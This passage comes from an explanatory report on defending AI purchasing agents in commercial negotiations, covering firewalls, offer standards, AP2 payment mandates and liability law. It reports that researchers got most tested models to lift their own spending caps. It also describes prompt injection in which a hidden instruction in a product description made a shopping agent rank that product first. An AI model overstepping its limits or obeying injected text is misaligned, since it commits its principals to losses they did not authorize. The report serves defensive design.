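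These tests give little evidence of how well the firewalls would hold up against an attacker that studies them. The outside agent in ConVerse can adjust its approach as it talks, but it is instructed to drop an attack after a few turns of resistance, and the benchmark's attacks were not designed to defeat this system. A determined seller could learn the vocabulary by watching which messages get an answer, then look for text that makes the converter choose the wrong value. Each test also used one model for both the assistant and the outside agent.

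### What passes through a valid field

The researchers found no remaining privacy failures in which manipulation had defeated the checking code. Usually the assistant had revealed the right kind of fact in too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" instead of "high-risk adventure activities". About three-quarters of the remaining security failures were upselling, mainly in insurance, where the outside agent used valid fields to offer real products that the user didn't need.

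A seller can also enter a false price or date. The conversion may make the lie more convincing, because it removes the boasts and urgency that might have raised suspicion. The researchers suggest comparing values with trusted sources and flagging implausible ones, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night. The format can't show whether a plausible value is true, so the buyer still needs outside checks.

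Some of the published examples also contain mistakes that the benchmark counted as successful defenses. In one, an outside agent arranging climbing and diving asked about the user's prescriptions. The converter dropped the question, and the assistant replied that the user had no special medical requirements that would affect the activities. The user's file listed an antidepressant and antihistamines, which a real diving company might need to know about. Leaving the question unanswered would have been safer than giving an unsupported assurance.

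In another example, the data firewall summarized insurance costs of €320 a month as between €100 and €200, and the assistant then asked for quotes in that range. Ordinary code can apply a rule that makes a number less precise, and it would not make this error.

A third example shows why a purchasing agent can't simply copy rules designed for personal assistants. A home buyer had a limit of $450,000, and the outside agent was promoting a house for $485,000. The buyer's assistant, protected by the firewalls, refused the house but asked for others between $400,000 and $450,000, which revealed the limit. The travel rules likewise allow the assistant to share the trip's budget. If the buyer's agent in the 1,000-unit deal did the same, it would reveal its $100 limit to the seller.

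The data firewall still lets the agent write prose, so a buyer that wants to protect its limit should restrict outgoing messages too. If its agent can send only a price, a quantity and a date, it can't reveal a private figure in an explanation, though the seller can still study the prices it sends.

### Terms that have no field

A narrow vocabulary can also make the agent miss a good deal. Suppose the seller offers 1,200 units at $91 each, and the buyer values every unit at $100, including the extra 200. The buyer would gain $10,800. If the vocabulary has no field for a conditional quantity, the converter drops the offer, and the agent may settle for 1,000 units at $93 each, which would gain the buyer only $7,000.

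The buyer can add a field for price at each quantity, but it has to know it needs one. A seller might next propose to keep the parts in the buyer's warehouse and charge for them only when the buyer uses them, which would need another field. The buyer's staff should regularly review what the converter has dropped and decide which fields to add. The agent should not add fields itself during a negotiation, because the seller could then persuade it to create one for whatever the seller wanted to say.

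Contract terms are harder to convert than prices. A warranty period fits in a number field, but the effect of a liability clause may depend on a single exception in its text. If the firewall treats the clause as a name and replaces it with "clause_1", the agent learns nothing about its contents. If the firewall passes the text through, the seller can again put instructions and persuasion in it. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantees are strongest where a vocabulary can list most of the possible values, and that open-ended work would need more free text.

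For many contract terms, a company's lawyers could write several versions of each clause in advance, and the agents would then exchange the versions' numbers. Twelve clauses with four versions each allow about 16.8 million contracts, and the seller can't hide a sentence in any of them because the buyer already holds the approved text. This works for familiar matters such as warranties, delivery and late payment, but a person should read any clause for which the seller insists on its own wording.

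### Draft standards for offers

If both companies use the same format, the seller can fill in the fields itself. The buyer then doesn't need a converter that might drop a fee, and the seller can sign exactly what it sends.

Agent-to-Agent Commercial Negotiation (A2CN), the draft behind the MACH Alliance prototype, is one standard for this. It covers mandates, negotiating sessions, offers and transaction records, according to its developers, as reported in Tech & Business' *New Protocol Enables AI Agents to Negotiate Commercial Deals Autonomously*. In the prototype, both companies' software enforces the order of moves, so neither side can send a counteroffer after the deal has closed. But suppliers can still send prose, so a buyer using such a standard has to discard any text outside the approved fields.

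Concordia Protocol, an open-source project, has the same weakness, because its example offers contain exact terms alongside a free-text field called "reasoning", where a counterpart could write anything. But its format can express more than a single price. In one example, a camera seller asks $2,000 if the buyer collects the camera and $2,050 if the seller ships it. The seller in the 1,000-unit deal could use the same structure to offer one price for 1,000 units and another for 1,200.

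Other drafts focus on making different companies' software behave consistently. *AGTP-Commerce* (Hood, 2026) proposes a common format for transaction information and leaves payment to other services. *A202 MCP Server* (Musse) describes a pre-release standard that includes rules on what an agent may disclose to whom. The standard also comes with test messages that compliant software must reject. Each message contains a single fault, so a developer can tell whether the software rejected it for the right reason.

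A July draft by Sharma (2026), in *PACT*, goes further and recommends against free-form negotiation between unsupervised agents. Instead, the buyer publishes a description of what it wants and sellers submit sealed bids. The lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. The draft is meant for agents that buy work from each other, but its method could also be used to buy parts.

Suppose three sellers could supply the 1,000 units for $80, $86 and $92 per unit, and all bid those amounts. The first wins and receives $86 per unit, so it gains $6,000 and the buyer gains $14,000. Bidding $84 would not have raised the winner's price, and bidding $87 would have lost it the order. If the sellers don't collude, each therefore does best by bidding its true minimum, and persuasion has no effect on the award.

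The draft requires the buyer to publish its maximum price. This does little harm when three sellers compete, but if only one bids and the maximum sets the price, that seller gets the full $100. Bids contain only a price and a bond, so a seller also can't propose 1,200 units. The job description is still prose, so it could contain instructions aimed at the sellers' agents. In the draft, Sharma tells those agents to treat the description as untrusted data, and makes the agreed acceptance test decisive if the description and the test conflict. In September, Sharma published a revision that focuses on liability and settlement.

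Models may also bid badly even when bidding their true value is the best strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao tested an auction in which three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. The agent with the highest valuation won all 30 auctions with each model. It always bid 90 when run on Llama 4 Scout, but did so only once on Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Bidding 100 did no harm because the rivals valued the item at much less. Against a rival that bid 95, the agent would have won but paid 5 more than it valued the item.

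## Limiting what a deceived agent can commit to

A buyer's agent will sometimes be deceived even if the buyer checks identities, claims and message formats. The buyer can still limit its losses by controlling what the agent can commit it to.

### Separating talking from committing

If a model can accept offers itself, a seller only has to persuade the model to get a deal. A safer design only lets the model propose deals. Ordinary software then compares the terms with limits set by the purchasing manager, and signs or refuses. The seller can't persuade this software because it never reads the seller's messages.

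| What the software checks | A deal it would stop in the 1,000-unit purchase |
|---|---|
| Price | $105 a unit |
| Quantity | 10,000 units at $90 each |
| Total, including every charge | $90 a unit plus a $12 handling fee, or $102,000 |
| Supplier | An order from a company the buyer has not approved |
| Payment account | An account number that arrived in a chat message |

The manager must keep the limits where the agent can't change them, since the Cornell Tech and Yale researchers got most of the models they tested to lift their own spending caps. The agent also shouldn't tell the seller why the software refused a deal, because a seller who knows that an offer exceeded a fixed limit can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range it could be in.

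Like any price limit, these checks still allow a price of $99 or used parts sold as new.

The model could also commit the buyer by accident. If it writes "we accept your offer" in a chat, the seller may argue that the message formed a contract, even though the software never signed anything. The buyer should agree with its suppliers beforehand that only a document signed by that software is binding.

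### How AP2 authorizes a purchase

Google's payment protocol, AP2, applies a similar separation. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026 (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*) and released version 0.2, which covers purchases made while the user is away. The FIDO Alliance's payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is now building on AP2.

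AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers what the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either kind can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to arrange, or closed, approving one particular purchase.

A user who is present sees the finished order and signs the closed mandates. For a purchase made in the user's absence, the user signs open mandates and the agent later signs closed ones. The 1,000-unit purchase could go like this:

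1. The buyer's agent drafts open mandates that name the part, the quantity, the permitted sellers, a maximum payment of $100,000 and an expiry time.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software, shows these limits to the purchasing manager. When the manager approves them, the software signs the mandates with the manager's key or with the key of the company that provides the agent. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
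3. The agent negotiates a price of $90. The seller writes out the order as a "checkout" and signs it.
4. The agent creates a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for $90,000, and signs both with its own key. Each contains a hash, or fingerprint, of the seller's checkout.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the manager's limits and issues a payment token for this order.
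6. The seller checks that the order matches the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same order.
7. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

The hash ties the payment to one checkout. If the seller raises the price to $99 after step 4, the new checkout has a different hash and the agent's mandates no longer match it. For the same reason, a thief can't use the payment mandate for another order.

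The user can also limit payment dates or set a total budget for a series of payments. If a company checking a mandate finds a limit its software doesn't recognize, it must treat the check as failed. It can then ask the user to return and approve the purchase directly.

The merchant checks the limits on items and quantity, which is a weakness when the merchant is dishonest. The credential provider sees the amount and the payee but not the goods. If a merchant persuaded the buyer's agent to sign for 700 units at a total of $100,000, only the merchant would be required to object. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* suggests having ordinary code verify each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. A buyer dealing with unfamiliar merchants should treat this check as essential.

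The open payment mandate, like a credential, could reveal the buyer's limit, because the seller's processor checks the payment against the mandate and a seller may act as its own processor. The seller would learn the limit too late to use it in this order, but could use it in the next one. The buyer could avoid this by setting the mandate's maximum at its target price.

### What a valid signature leaves open

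AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It lists the danger that injected text will make an agent choose a bad product, and relies on limits set by the user to cap the loss.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested an earlier version of the protocol in January. They built a shopping system of four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. The user was present to approve the purchase. The researchers ran ten trials without an attack and ten with each of two attacks.

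In one attack, a merchant hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first. The agent did so in all ten trials with the attack and none of the ten without it. In six of the attacked trials, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted, such as a particular brand. The other four were harder to judge because the product partly fitted the request.

In the other attack, a dishonest user tried to get other customers' data from the system. This worked in two of ten trials, and in three more the system partially attempted to get the data. In one of the successful trials, the system accepted the user's claim to be someone else without checking it again. A counterpart agent would not normally have this kind of access, and ordinary access controls outside the model could prevent the leak.

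The samples are small, so ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, and two in ten are compatible with anything from about 3% to 56%. The ranking test also ended before any purchase, so it doesn't show how often a user would have noticed the problem and refused.

The attacks did not need to break any signature. Suppose one agent accepts $99 because every other seller asked for more, while another accepts $99 because hidden text made it ignore an offer of $88. Both agents sign the same terms with valid keys, so both signatures pass verification. A signature can prove who approved an order and its exact terms, but it does not record which offers the agent rejected or why.

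Version 0.2 only partly addresses this. A mandate that names one model of shoe would block the purchase of a different one, but a mandate that allows several leaves the choice to the agent. The buyer's software could catch the ignored $88 offer by recording every offer outside the language model and refusing to sign when a cheaper equivalent is available. This check is harder when offers differ in quality or delivery time.

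### Why a cap on each deal is not enough

Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 small purchases a year and 0.5% of them, or 50, are bad deals. GPT-5.1 sellers accepted losing deals at the same rate in Microsoft's test of generated tactics. If software limits each payment to $200, the company can lose only $200 on a bad deal even if the seller delivers nothing, so its expected loss is at most $10,000 a year.

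If the deals are independent, luck changes this total only modestly. The number of bad deals has a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 7

so there will rarely be more than 65, which would cost $13,000.

But an attacker that finds a working tactic can repeat it. Suppose the rate is 0.5% because one tactic in 200 always works and the others never do. An attacker that tries them one by one will find the working tactic after about 100 attempts on average. If it takes part in 1,000 of the year's purchases, it can win about 900 of them. The buyer loses $180,000, although no payment exceeds $200.

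The buyer also needs a cap on total spending, because a cap for each supplier won't be enough if the attacker can return under new names. A limit of $2,000 a month on payments to all new suppliers combined would keep losses to them within $24,000 a year, though it would also delay purchases from honest newcomers. AP2's budget limit applies to repeated payments under one mandate, so a company with many mandates has to add up its spending across them itself.

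Finding bad deals quickly also limits losses. An attacker that wins three deals a day takes $18,000 in a month. If the buyer tests a random sample of deliveries as they arrive, it may notice the bad deals after a few days and suspend its agent. It could also divide its purchases among agents that run on different models, but this helps only if the same tactic doesn't work on all of them.

### Approvals that people grant without reading

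A company can require a person to approve large orders, as the MACH Alliance prototype does above $9,100. A seller could avoid that limit by splitting an $18,000 order into two of $9,000, so the software should add up related orders before applying the limit.

If too many orders need approval, people stop reading them. Suppose a manager receives 100 orders a day and needs six minutes to check each one properly, which adds up to ten hours of work. If the manager reads only a quarter of the orders and catches 80% of the bad ones among those, the manager stops only 20% of all bad orders. Sending the manager the 25 riskiest orders would be better, and checking them would take two and a half hours. In the prototype, more than half of the purchases negotiated by a language model needed approval, so a busy company using those settings could soon have this problem.

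If the deceived agent also writes the summary that the manager reads, the summary may repeat the seller's false claims. AP2 reduces this risk by requiring the approval screen to run without a language model, but the agent still drafts the mandate that the screen displays. The screen should add facts from the buyer's own records, such as the $88 it paid last time and a competing offer of $90, to give the manager a reason to stop before approving a price of $99.

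A company can check whether its managers read the orders they approve by occasionally adding a test order that they should reject. A careless approval can leave the company worse off in a dispute, because the signed mandate will show that a person saw and accepted the exact terms.

### Delayed payment and refunds

Businesses often pay suppliers 30 days after delivery. That delay helps protect a buyer whose agent has been deceived, because the buyer can inspect the parts before paying the $90,000. The buyer can also use AP2's date limits to prevent an early payment. But a delay helps only if the buyer can still cancel, and the AP2 sample code that Louck examined did not check whether anyone had revoked a token.

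Mao and colleagues point out that blockchain transfers are usually final. They cite an unaudited estimate that agents on the Virtuals platform made more than $3 million in transactions with each other without escrow or verification. Card payments are easier to dispute, but the buyer still has to persuade the card issuer that something went wrong.

The buyer could also negotiate a right to return the parts for a refund. Suppose the seller charges $1 a unit for this right, or $1,000 in total, and a bad deal without it would cost the buyer $20,000. If refunds always worked, the right would be worth buying when the chance of a bad deal was above 5%. If the seller might disappear, it should have to leave the buyer's payment in escrow.

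### When an agent's agreement binds its principal

If the buyer's agent agrees to $99, it will usually be too late for the company to object. Every U.S. state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents made it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the party it would bind. American agency law generally treats a program as its user's tool, so a company can't easily argue that its software exceeded its authority.

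A 2005 United Nations convention has a similar rule on automated contracts for countries that have joined it. A 2024 UN model law goes further, although it has no force until a country enacts it. By default, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected that action. A seller that used hidden text to make the buyer's agent accept $105 therefore probably couldn't rely on that acceptance.

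Under existing law, the buyer may be able to undo a contract because of a misrepresentation or a mistake. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has a rule for people who make an error while dealing with an electronic agent, but it does not cover two agents dealing with each other. Under another rule in the Act, which does cover two agents, a company that follows an agreed procedure for detecting errors can avoid the effect of an error that the other company missed because it did not follow the procedure. This is another reason to agree on signing procedures in advance.

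The best-known case on mistakes by trading programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of market prices. Quoine's software then began closing some customers' positions and bought ether for them from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when market data was missing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible.

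The majority held that Quoine had broken its contract. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, they looked at what its programmer knew or believed from the writing of the program until the trades. They found that the programmer had not set the price expecting that someone would trade at it only by mistake. One judge dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

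The court's approach is harder to apply to a language model than to the programs in the case, which always give the same output for the same input. If a company instructs its agent to send hidden commands, the company clearly knows about them. But if the agent learns in training that a false claim about billing software wins deals, its developers may not know about the tactic. A buyer that had to prove the developers knew would probably lose, but the dissenting judge's approach could still help it.

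### Who pays when the money has gone

Even if the buyer can undo the contract, the seller may not return its money, and its bank may not have to reimburse it. American consumers have limited liability for unauthorized electronic transfers. But if a consumer gives someone else access to an account, that person's transfers usually count as authorized until the consumer notifies the bank. How this rule applies to an AI agent is unsettled.

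Companies have less protection. Under the commercial code that governs business transfers, a bank can usually charge a customer for a payment order that nobody at the company authorized, if the order passed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the bank and the customer had agreed on. A deceived agent that holds valid credentials would pass such a procedure, so the buyer in the 1,000-unit deal would probably have to recover its $90,000 from the seller.

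In November 2026, Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). In September, six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and privacy breaches, according to Ofonagoro's *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (2026).

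A Chinese account of the warning, 金融界's *美银等多家银行警告：“AI 代购”或增加诈骗、欺诈和数据隐私泄露风险* (2026), describes consumers who don't know whether they would be protected if something went wrong, or whom to ask for help. The banks also warned that agents might steer people toward payment methods with weaker protection. They planned to ask policymakers for rules on disclosing when an agent takes part in a transaction, making its decisions more transparent, and protecting customers' data. The account mentions no proposal for dividing losses.

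Card companies are working on better evidence. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the parties to a payment access information about what the consumer authorized. AP2's signed mandates serve the same purpose. Its designers leave the payment networks to decide who is liable.

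Such records would help a buyer whose agent paid $105 when its limit was $100. But they could hurt a buyer whose agent was tricked into paying $99, because they would show that the buyer had authorized the price.
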